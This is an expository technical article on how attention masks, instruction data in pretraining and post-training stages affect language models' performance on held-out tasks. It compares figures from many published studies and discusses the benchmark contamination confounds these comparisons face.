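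Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much the causal mask can hurt performance. They gave 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about a text. The models averaged 69.3% when the text came before the question and options and 54.5% when it came after, about the same as with no text at all. The same change lowered the score of Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder, by only 2.3 points. Instruction tuning hardly narrowed the gap. Across nine pairs of models, it was 14.7 points for the base versions and 14.1 for the tuned ones.

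Putting the text last is the worst case for a decoder, because the vectors for the answer options then contain nothing from the text. Repeating the options after the text recovered 8.2 points. In the usual order, the text comes first, so the vectors for the options can include information from all of it. To measure how much the causal mask lowers performance in that order, researchers have to train the same model with both causal and bidirectional attention.

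### Four comparisons

Three of the comparisons come from the 2022 BigScience experiment and the two Google studies of 2025. The fourth comes from *Bitune* (2024), in which Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano tuned existing decoders with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows scores after instruction tuning, with differences calculated from unrounded scores where available.

| Study | Model and test | Causal input | Bidirectional input | Difference |
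|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4.8-billion decoder, T0-Eval | 52.1 | 52.0 | −0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.8-billion decoder, EAI-Eval | 51.3 | 52.3 | 1.0 |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | DecLLM 8B, zero-shot | 58.3 | 63.0 | 4.8 |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | DecLLM 4B, few-shot | 57.2 | 56.0 | −1.3 |
| Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues | 2B-2B encoder-decoder | 41.7 | 46.4 | 4.7 |
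| Kopiczko and colleagues | Gemma 2B, zero-shot | 45.7 | 47.9 | 2.2 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 70.4 | 71.9 | 1.5 |

In 2022, removing the causal mask only during tuning, so that the model could read the input in both directions, made almost no difference on T0-Eval. Wang and colleagues reached 54.9 on that benchmark by adding a stage of span-corruption training before tuning. On EAI-Eval, removing the mask only during tuning did as well as adding that stage.

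The same study includes a cleaner test of bidirectional attention, using two decoders pretrained on span corruption from the start. They had the same size and training data, and differed only in whether their attention was causal or bidirectional. After tuning, the bidirectional decoder scored 4.9 points higher on T0-Eval and 3.9 points higher on EAI-Eval. These gains equal about half of the encoder-decoder's lead over the same causal decoder on T0-Eval, and nearly all of it on EAI-Eval. Bidirectional attention therefore helped considerably when the model had used it throughout pretraining.

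### A bidirectional decoder against an encoder-decoder

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues removed the causal mask during tuning at all five sizes of DecLLM. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the causal decoder and of the encoder-decoder with the same number of parameters.

| Parameters | Zero-shot | Change from causal | Lead over encoder-decoder | Few-shot | Change from causal | Lead over encoder-decoder |
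|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 33.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 31.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 billion | 50.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 billion | 56.2 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 56.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 4 billion | 58.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 56.0 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| 8 billion | 63.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 62.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The bidirectional decoder had the highest zero-shot score at every size. The attention pattern is enough to explain any small lead the encoder-decoder had at equal parameter counts.

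The drop at 4 billion parameters in few-shot testing looks more like noise than a real loss in performance. The bidirectional 4-billion-parameter decoder scored slightly below the 2-billion-parameter one, which is odd for a model twice the size. The team reports no repeated runs.

At equal computation, the encoder-decoder's advantage shrinks but doesn't quite disappear when the decoder also reads the input in both directions. In zero-shot testing, the encoder-decoder led a causal decoder one size smaller by 1.8 to 6.5 points, but its results against a bidirectional one ranged from 0.5 points behind to 1.6 ahead. In few-shot testing, it still led the bidirectional decoder by 3.2 and 5.4 points in two of the three pairings. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the encoder-decoder keeps the better trade-off between quality and computation. Their few-shot scores support this conclusion better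 than their zero-shot scores do.

Because the tuning data covered most of the test tasks, these averages say little about whether bidirectional attention improves cross-task generalisation.

### Taking bidirectional attention away from an encoder

Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues tested the reverse by keeping the causal mask in the encoder of their 2B-2B model. After supervised tuning, this version scored 4.7 points below the one with a bidirectional encoder, which beat Gemma 2 2B by 7.4 points. Bidirectional attention therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of that lead. The doubled parameters or the extra training could explain the rest.

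The model with the causal encoder already scored 4.1 points lower than the bidirectional one before tuning. The two averages use different tests, but the similar gaps before and after tuning suggest that bidirectional attention improved the model in general and did little to increase the gain from tuning.

### Bitune: using both kinds of attention

Kopiczko and colleagues went further than lifting the mask. Their method, Bitune, processes the prompt twice, once with causal and once with bidirectional attention, and uses a separate set of small LoRA corrections for each pass. It then mixes the keys and values, the vectors through which later tokens attend to the prompt:

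K = (1 − α) K_causal + α K_bidirectional

The values get the same treatment, and each layer learns its own α for each. The model then generates its answer with ordinary causal attention.

The team tuned five decoders on about 10,000 requests answered by GPT-4, then tested them on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Base model | Ordinary LoRA | Bitune | Difference |
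|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 45.7 | 49.7 | 4.0 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 63.9 | 64.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 54.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.8 | 71.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.4 | 72.7 | 2.3 |

Some of Bitune's gain comes from parts of the method other than bidirectional attention. With two causal passes, it beat ordinary LoRA by 1.2 points on Gemma 2B and 0.7 on Llama 3 8B. Making the second pass bidirectional added another 2.8 and 1.6 points, respectively. The near-zero result for Gemma 7B is hard to attribute to size, since two models about as large improved. The team used the learning rates from the ordinary LoRA runs, which if anything put Bitune at a disadvantage.

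### Why the 2022 and 2025 results differ

No experiment has varied the likely causes one at a time in these models, so what follows is conjecture.

Too little tuning may explain part of the 2022 result, but it can't explain all of it. A causally pretrained decoder has never used attention from earlier tokens to later ones, and may need training with it before it benefits. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tuned on about 195 million examples, which is more than the 2022 study's 13 billion tokens if the average example was longer than 67 tokens. It probably was, because many Flan prompts contain a whole paragraph. But Kopiczko and colleagues used at most 15 million tokens, counting repeats, and removing the causal mask still helped.

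Pretraining length fits the results better. The 2022 decoder had trained on 219 billion tokens before the switch, and DecLLM had trained on 1.6 trillion. A better-trained decoder may have vectors that are easier to reuse under a new mask. But the opposite was equally plausible, because longer causal pretraining also gives a model more time to specialise in causal attention.

The tests differed too. T0-Eval holds out whole kinds of task, while DecLLM was tested mostly on familiar kinds. If bidirectional attention mainly helps a model learn its tuning tasks, it would raise DecLLM's average but not T0-Eval scores. Bitune's gains are evidence against a strong version of this explanation, because they came on multiple-choice tests that looked little like its tuning data. Those gains are also close to the one-point gain on EAI-Eval, so the 2022 result is less of an outlier than it looks from T0-Eval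 alone.

The models' different position schemes may also matter. The 2022 decoder used T5's scheme, which learns a separate adjustment for each range of distances between tokens. Causal pretraining doesn't train the adjustments for later tokens. DecLLM's rotary embeddings encode positions with a fixed formula that also covers later tokens. Neither study tested whether this affected the results.

Work on other kinds of model gives some support to the idea that the sudden change of mask is the problem:

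- Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, pretrained 470-million-parameter models with both causal and bidirectional attention. Lifting the mask over the prompt then raised scores by more than a point with no further training.
- *Learn Before Represent* (2026) found that a model turning text into vectors for search did better if it stayed causal after a causal training stage, and blames the shift between the two.
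- *PreDiff-LM* (2026), which converts decoders into diffusion models, keeps the prompt causal on the grounds that a bidirectional mask would disturb computations learned in pretraining.

This would also explain why span corruption helped on T0-Eval in 2022, since it trained the decoder with the new mask for 51 billion tokens. But bidirectional attention doesn't always help. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a model that plans chemical syntheses, did no better overall with it than with a causal mask.

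### What it costs in a conversation

Even if bidirectional input attention adds several points and no parameters, not all chatbots use it, in large part because causal attention lets a model reuse its work. Because hₜ doesn't depend on later tokens, adding text to the end of a conversation leaves every earlier vector unchanged. The system can therefore store the earlier tokens' keys and values in a KV cache and process only the new tokens.

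With bidirectional attention over the whole input, each new message changes the vectors of all the earlier ones, so the stored values are out of date and the model has to process the conversation again from the beginning. In a conversation of k turns with n tokens each, a causal decoder processes kn tokens, while a fully bidirectional one processes n + 2n + … + kn = nk(k + 1)/2. For ten turns of 500 tokens, the causal decoder processes 5,000 tokens and the bidirectional one 27,500. An encoder-decoder that puts the whole conversation in its encoder has the same problem.

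Developers could keep the cache valid by making attention bidirectional only within each message. But the model would still compute the vectors for a document in the first message without the question in the third, which is the limitation developers were trying to remove.

Reading the input in both directions also increases the compute needed for training. A causal decoder can learn from every answer in a conversation in one pass. With full bidirectional attention, the model needs a separate pass for each answer, because the input before that answer could otherwise attend to later messages.

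Bitune takes only slightly longer than ordinary LoRA to answer a single question. Using Llama 3 8B with a 50-token prompt and a 200-token answer, Kopiczko and colleagues measured 11.65 seconds for Bitune and 11.48 for LoRA. With a 200-token prompt and a 50-token answer, the times were 2.73 and 2.39 seconds. Training took about three times as long with Bitune, partly because it processes each prompt twice. Lifting the causal mask without using Bitune avoids the second pass.

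### Larger decoders and written reasoning

The decoders in these comparisons have at most about 8 billion parameters. Tay and colleagues experimented on the much larger PaLM in 2022, but they changed the training objective along with the attention, so their results can't isolate the effect of attention.

Large commercial models provide indirect evidence. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) gave each model the prompt twice. Attention stays causal, but every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Across seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, this significantly improved 47 of 70 results and significantly worsened none. Up to 14 of those improvements came from two tasks designed to show the effect, so at least 33 of the 56 results on standard benchmarks improved. Padding the prompt to the same length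 with full stops didn't help, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The causal mask evidently still makes large tuned decoders perform somewhat worse, but most of the loss disappears when they write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so its tokens can draw on both the passage and the question. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt helped in only 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one. Similarly, Ok and Lee found that Gemini 3 Flash lost 11.8 points when the text came last, but only 2.0 when it reasoned first. Bidirectional attention would therefore probably help a current reasoning model less than it helped DecLLM, though neither study tuned a large model with both masks.

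## Whether a held-out task is still unseen by a modern model

In 2021, Wei and colleagues held out entailment by removing its whole cluster of datasets from the tuning data. This keeps the task unseen only if the base model was not already trained on entailment questions, and many current base models probably were. Developers now often include instructions with answers in pretraining, or in midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition but often includes instruction-formatted text. Training on such text gives the base model some of the improvement that instruction tuning would have added, so the gain from tuning looks smaller.

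### Instruction data before instruction tuning

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the best-documented training mixes. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its midtraining used 100 billion tokens, of which 5.0% came from Flan data, 1.1% from Tulu 3, a newer instruction-tuning dataset, and another 8% or so from written reasoning. The developers included all three to prepare the model for later tuning. The 5 billion Flan tokens are about 20 times as many as Wei and colleagues used to tune FLAN. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the data mix for the previous version, OLMo 2, contained 17.0 billion tokens of Flan data.

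Pretraining can also expose a model to instruction data indirectly. Olmo 3's developers filtered web pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included instruction and chat datasets. The web text in Olmo 3's pretraining is therefore probably closer to instruction data than a random sample of the web would be.

NVIDIA includes synthetic data in the style of supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, in the pretraining of its Nemotron 3 models, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The largest, Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token. For Ultra, NVIDIA also generated new questions from the training sets, but not the test sets, of many public benchmarks, keeping the structure, difficulty and answer format of the originals. In a trial on another Nemotron model, adding this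 data raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, and on MMLU-Pro from 64.8 to 66.6. Ultra's legal data also includes an entailment dataset, with hypotheses and answers appended to the contracts they refer to.

EngGPT2's developers trained it on an SFT-style dataset that NVIDIA had released for pretraining, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that this dataset includes MMLU-style questions. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a second pretraining phase of 4 trillion tokens with a larger share of instruction-formatted data, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes midtraining on a large collection of instructions and responses. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an earlier case, in which Yi-Lightning's developers introduced instruction data in the last 12.5% of its pretraining tokens.

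In at least one case, midtraining was itself instruction tuning. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of models that reuse the same layers several times, describes midtraining on instruction-response pairs with the conventional instruction-tuning loss, using about 100 billion tokens, roughly eight times as many as T0's tuning. An experiment that used the resulting model as an untuned baseline would measure the effect of a second round of tuning.

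### How much a small share of instruction data adds

These reports show that exposure is common, but they rarely show how much it changes a base model's score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili measured this directly in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They took one checkpoint of a decoder-only model with 1.9 billion parameters and continued pretraining it in two separate runs of 50,000 steps each. The only difference was that instruction data made up 7% of the training data in one run. The scores below are for the two base models, before any separate instruction tuning.

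| Test | Without instruction data | With 7% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8 | 51.2 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.8 | 59.6 | 16.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.6 | 78.9 | 17.3 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 | 16.1 |
| HumanEval | 12.2 | 18.3 | 6.1 |
| HellaSwag | 63.2 | 57.8 | −5.4 |

Several of these differences are as large as the tuning gains in earlier studies. The drop on HellaSwag also resembles the effect of instruction tuning, which slightly lowered FLAN's score on the same test. But of the two base models Bilibili released, the one trained with instruction data scored 18 points higher on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The released model's instruction data may have contained more questions like HellaSwag's.

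The chat model was built only from the base model that had been trained on instruction data. Tuning both base models on the same data would show whether the one trained without it can match the other. Both are public, so other researchers could do this fairly cheaply.

### An invented example of a hidden gain

Suppose two base models have the same size and architecture, but only one had instruction data in its pretraining. Researchers tune both on the same tasks and test them on a task absent from the tuning data.

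| | Clean base model | Exposed base model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before tuning | 40 | 66 |
| Score after tuning | 72 | 72 |
| Tuning gain | 32 | 6 |
| Share of errors removed | 53% | 18% |

The two models perform equally well after tuning, but the measured gain is more than five times as large for the model that had not seen instruction data beforehand. The other model's base score already included 26 points from such data. Comparing the share of errors removed doesn't correct for this.

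If a small model from 2022 had not seen a held-out task in pretraining and a large model from 2026 had, a smaller gain in the large model would look like evidence that instruction tuning works less well in large models. Comparisons within one model family are safer because the sizes usually share most of their pretraining data. Exposure is therefore a less likely explanation for the MMLU gains that shrink with size within PaLM and LLaMA than for a difference between LLaMA and a current model.

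### Practising the test's task type

A base model can gain from exposure without having encountered any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report instruction data in pretraining. To compare the groups at equal compute, they fitted this equation:

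A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the log of the compute at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, r is chance accuracy and ε is random error. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage in accuracy at the same compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the two groups no longer differed significantly on either test. Individual models also moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking.

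Newer models probably do better on MMLU because they are better at lettered multiple-choice questions, not because they memorised leaked test questions. Memorised answers should help with or without the letters, but the newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed them. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each answer as a continuation. When the researchers listed the same answers with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU.

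The team also reproduced the gap deliberately. Fine-tuning only some of the older models on task data gave them an advantage similar to that of the newer models, and fine-tuning all of them removed that advantage. This makes it more likely that exposure to task data caused the original gap, although most developers don't publish enough about their data to prove it for each model.

Exposure also changes the size at which an ability seems to appear. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about the pretraining compute of Pythia 6.9B. After the models trained on 64,000 multiple-choice examples, the rise began at about the compute of Pythia 410M. A size threshold like the one in the FLAN experiment could therefore partly reflect how familiar the models were with the kind of question in the test.

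### What the correction can and cannot measure

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation data. Agreement between the benchmarks' model rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

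The method shows which base model will do best after training on a particular task. It can't directly measure cross-task generalisation, because the extra training means the test task is no longer held out. To measure that, researchers would have to teach all the models the answer format using other tasks, then test them on a new one.

The choice of extra training data also matters. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Instead of a separate training set, they propose using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The model trains first on one labelled question and then on the benchmark's unlabelled questions, where its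 own most common answer to each question counts as correct.

Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, though versions that had learned from a stronger teacher model kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. Their evidence is weaker than the 27-point figure makes it seem, because the earlier scores came from published papers and the later ones from their own tests. The extra training may also have taught the base model some maths. It helped nearly as much on questions left out of that training, which is evidence against memorisation but not against a real improvement in skill.

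### Instruction following after training on answers alone

A base model may be able to follow instructions even if its developers never deliberately trained it on any. For *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Stanford researchers tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on LIMA's answers with the instructions removed. They also tuned each model on a single narrow task. The table gives each tuned model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate, in per cent, against the same base model tuned on LIMA with the instructions included, so 50 would mean the two did equally well.

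| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA answers only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on answers alone did nearly as well as ordinary tuning, even though it can't teach a model which answer belongs to which instruction. The base models could evidently match answers to instructions already. Untuned Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than a random answer to another instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after tuning. Before tuning, though, the model did not tend to produce answers.

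Three handwritten rules that adjusted Llama-2-7B's word probabilities gave it some of that tendency without any training. The rules made the model more likely to stop as an answer grew longer, discouraged repeated words and changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. With these rules, it won 24.4% of comparisons.

Llama-2's pretraining data is not public, so it could have contained instruction data. OLMo-7B's developers did not intentionally include any, and its results were similar, so the effect does not require deliberate exposure. Accidental exposure is still possible because the web contains many questions followed by answers.

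These results make gains on held-out tasks harder to interpret. If a model tuned on poems then writes a good biography, it presumably didn't learn about biographies from the poems. Likewise, some of the gain after tuning on hundreds of tasks may come from learning to answer at all, as it probably did for Tk-Instruct. Comparing the model with a copy tuned only on answers would help show how much. But AlpacaEval mostly contains ordinary requests, and performance on a task with unfamiliar rules may depend much more on the instructions used in tuning.

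### The case for teaching instructions in pretraining

Some researchers don't consider exposure a flaw. A user who wants a correct answer doesn't care which stage of training taught the model to give it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and object only to comparisons that ignore it. NVIDIA says its benchmark-style questions are meant to help abilities transfer between tasks, which is also the aim of instruction tuning.

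*FineInstructions* (2026) takes this idea furthest by pretraining models from scratch on instructions and answers alone. It used about 18 million templates, based on real users' requests, to turn web documents into billions of these examples. The resulting models gave better free-form answers than models given ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. If instruction data works well throughout pretraining, there is little reason to save it for a short final stage.

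This is a good argument about how to build models, and it also suggests a better way to measure the effect of instruction data. Researchers can compare models trained with and without it at any stage, instead of measuring only what the last stage adds. By that measure, the gains in Bilibili's experiment are evidence for instruction training in a small decoder. They don't show that the model generalises to new kinds of task, because the instruction data may have included the kinds used in the tests.

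### What a clean test needs

A clean test would start with a documented corpus that researchers can search for the test's task type as well as its exact questions. Removing copied test questions, as Olmo 3's developers did, leaves the Flan tasks in place. Researchers also need a matched model trained without instruction data. They can get one without repeating all of pretraining if the developers release a checkpoint from before that data was added, as Bilibili did. To judge a dataset with even less compute, Olmo 3's developers train one copy of a model on 5 billion tokens of the dataset plus 5 billion of web text, and another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text.

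The test also needs new kinds of tasks, not just recent or secret questions. Hugging Face chose GPQA and the reasoning test MuSR for its public leaderboard partly because models were unlikely to have trained on their questions. Newer models still had an advantage on both, but it disappeared after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on other multiple-choice questions. Small changes in format matter too. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, newer models kept a 2.4-point lead after training mostly on four-option questions. When the team cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

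Researchers also need a shared protocol that uses the same tuning data, prompts and scoring for every model, with a learning rate suited to each. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a game-theory paper, gives another reason to tune all models alike before testing. It proves that, under mild conditions, doing so leads to a stable outcome in which models rank by their underlying quality, whereas current benchmarks have no such outcome.

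It is less clear whether researchers can skip the tuning and predict its results from the base model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that a base model's perplexity predicted its performance after fine-tuning. But *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that similar measures did not reliably predict results after tuning, and instead compares models after giving each the same SFT. The first study covered models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, while the second compared variants of a midtraining recipe for coding models. Perplexity is probably precise enough to separate a weak model from a strong one, but not to rank two similar ones.

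Researchers could pretrain a model with and without instruction data, then test both versions before and after the same instruction tuning. The gain for the version without instruction data would be what the early papers tried to measure, and the gain for the other version would be what most current papers report. This experiment would be expensive at the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The base model that NVIDIA released had already trained on SFT-style data, so making a version without it would mean repeating at least the part of the 20-trillion-token pretraining that included that data.

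## New tasks after supervised tuning and reinforcement learning in large decoders

Training for FLAN and T0 ended with instruction tuning, but developers now add at least two more stages. A current chatbot's score on a new task therefore reflects several kinds of training, and readers can isolate the effect of instruction tuning only when developers publish scores after each stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports these scores for decoder-only models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

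### Three stages after pretraining

Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. Each stage would use this request differently.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model on one good answer to the request. Instruction tuning is SFT on many kinds of instruction.

Preference training uses two answers, a better one (y₊) and a worse one (y₋). Lambert and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose basic loss is

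L = −log σ(β [log p(y₊ | x)/p₀(y₊ | x) − log p(y₋ | x)/p₀(y₋ | x)])

Here p is the model being trained, p₀ is a frozen copy from the start of the stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to produce the better recipe rather than the worse one.

In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. For the recipe, the program only has to check for repeated words. GRPO, a common method, has the model write several answers to the same request and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 recipes pass and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing recipe is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the passing recipes more likely and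 the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model can't learn from the comparison, so *Olmo 3* discards such groups.

The supervised data has changed since the T5 period too. Of the 939,344 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data, about 10% come from the Flan Collection and 36% are maths problems. Olmo 3 Think, a version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before answering, was trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples. More than 70% are in the maths and coding categories, and none come from Flan, although Olmo 3's midtraining included Flan data.

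### Most of the score on unseen tests was there after SFT

Lambert and colleagues set aside some tests and did not look at the scores on them while developing their models. This is a weaker safeguard than FLAN's, because the tuning data could still include the same kind of task, such as maths problems, which make up one of the unseen tests. The table gives scores after SFT and after all three stages.

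| Unseen test | 8B, SFT | 8B, final | 70B, SFT | 70B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 31.9 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 48.0 |
| AGIEval (entrance exams) | 56.2 | 59.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 35.4 | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 11.5 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 21.6 |
| IFEval-OOD (new constraints) | 17.6 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 27.8 |
| Average | 29.9 | 32.4 | 41.0 | 44.4 |

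The two later stages added 2.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.4 at 70 billion. The larger model gained more only because of the programming test, which has just 148 problems. Without that test, the later stages added 4.2 points to the smaller model and 1.9 to the larger one.

For the 405-billion-parameter model, the comparison of training stages covers only the tests that guided development. On those tests, preference training and RL together raised its average by 3.2 points, from 77.5 to 80.7. The gains were 4.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.6 at 70 billion, on a slightly different set of tests. These later stages may matter a little less in larger models, but the differences are small and the largest model had a much shorter RL stage.

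Olmo 3 Think shows a similar division at 7 billion parameters. Its average across 17 published measures was 62.2 after SFT, 64.3 after preference training and 67.1 after RL. Its developers also found that more SFT on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made Olmo 3 Think worse. The same kind of answers helped in preference training, where the developers paired each one with a worse answer from a much smaller Qwen model.

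### What SFT adds to the base model

None of these comparisons includes the base model, so they show what the later stages added to SFT, not what SFT added to pretraining. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap. It reports scores for the base models and every later stage of a model family from a group of Swiss public institutions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers also kept six benchmarks out of all development decisions. Three of those six have base scores and appear first in the table, followed by two tests that did guide development.

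| Test | 8B: base | SFT | Final | 70B: base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 37.2 | 33.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 | 38.1 | 50.5 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 67.8 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Multilingual ARC | 37.5 | 36.5 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 41.8 |
| BBH | 60.2 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.5 | 40.1 | 49.2 | 43.8 | 46.3 | 56.9 |

SFT alone raised the average score on the three held-out benchmarks by only 1.2 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one. The entire gain came from GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of a maths test used to guide development. SFT lowered both models' scores on the other two benchmarks.

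These differences reflect more than tuning, because Xu and colleagues tested the tuned models in a chat format and the base models without one, and on GSM8K-Platinum they gave solved examples only to the base models. A base model that has already trained on instruction data also has less to gain from tuning. Still, SFT barely changed the averages at 8 and 70 billion parameters, whereas T0 gained 19 points on its held-out tests.

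Xu and colleagues ran RL before preference training. From SFT to the final model, the average score on the development tests rose by 7.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 9.0 at 70 billion, but the average on the six held-out benchmarks rose by only 3.5 and 3.2. Most of that smaller rise came from AGIEval, which went up by 12.4 points at both sizes. Some of the AGIEval gain only made up for what the model had apparently lost in SFT.

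### From familiar constraints to unfamiliar ones

Constraints on an answer, such as "use no word twice", are convenient for testing generalisation because a short program can check them. The standard test, IFEval, uses 25 kinds of constraint. Tülu 3's SFT data contains about 30,000 examples that cover all 25. To see whether the skill extended to other kinds, Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD, which uses 52 new ones. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 on IFEval and 17.6 on IFEval-OOD.

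They also tried leaving out parts of the SFT data. Without the machine-written "persona" data, which includes the constraint examples, the IFEval score fell by 19 points, to 53.6. The IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0. Training on 25 kinds of constraint therefore had no measurable effect on performance on the 52 kinds in IFEval-OOD.

SFT on maths carried over to a new maths test, unlike SFT on constraints, which did not carry over to new constraints. Removing the maths data lowered the score on MATH, a development test, by 8 points and the score on the unseen DeepMind Mathematics by 9. This is probably because the two maths tests share many steps, whereas learning to count paragraphs is little help with putting an emoji at the end of every sentence.

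Several of the same researchers then built a larger test, IFBench. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes its 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In 2025, leading models including Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on the test. Xu and colleagues tested newer open models in 2026. The scores here are for models answering without written reasoning.

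| Smaller and larger model | IFEval, smaller | IFBench, smaller | IFEval, larger | IFBench, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | 84.3 | 34.3 | 88.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | 75.0 | 25.7 | 90.2 | 41.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B and 3.1 32B | 82.8 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 38.0 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B and 70B | 87.1 | 35.3 | 87.8 | 25.7 |

Every model in the table scored more than 40 points lower on IFBench. In three of the four families, the larger model did better on unfamiliar constraints, by 10 to 16 points. In the Apertus family, the smaller model did better, perhaps because the two sizes had different preference training. Gemma 4 31B had the best score without written reasoning, 50.3.

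Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on IFEval's constraints. Overfitting is surely part of the cause, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, and a harder test would lower scores even for a model trained on neither test's constraints. The Tülu 3 experiment gives a rough idea of how much overfitting contributed. Removing the persona data closed about a third of the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar tests, though other training data may have contained similar constraints.

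Published IFBench scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B's developers report a score of 68.1, the highest in their comparison, but Xu and colleagues measured 23.0 for the same model. They warn that automatic scoring can miss the answers of models that write out their reasoning, which may have happened here. Scores from different reports therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

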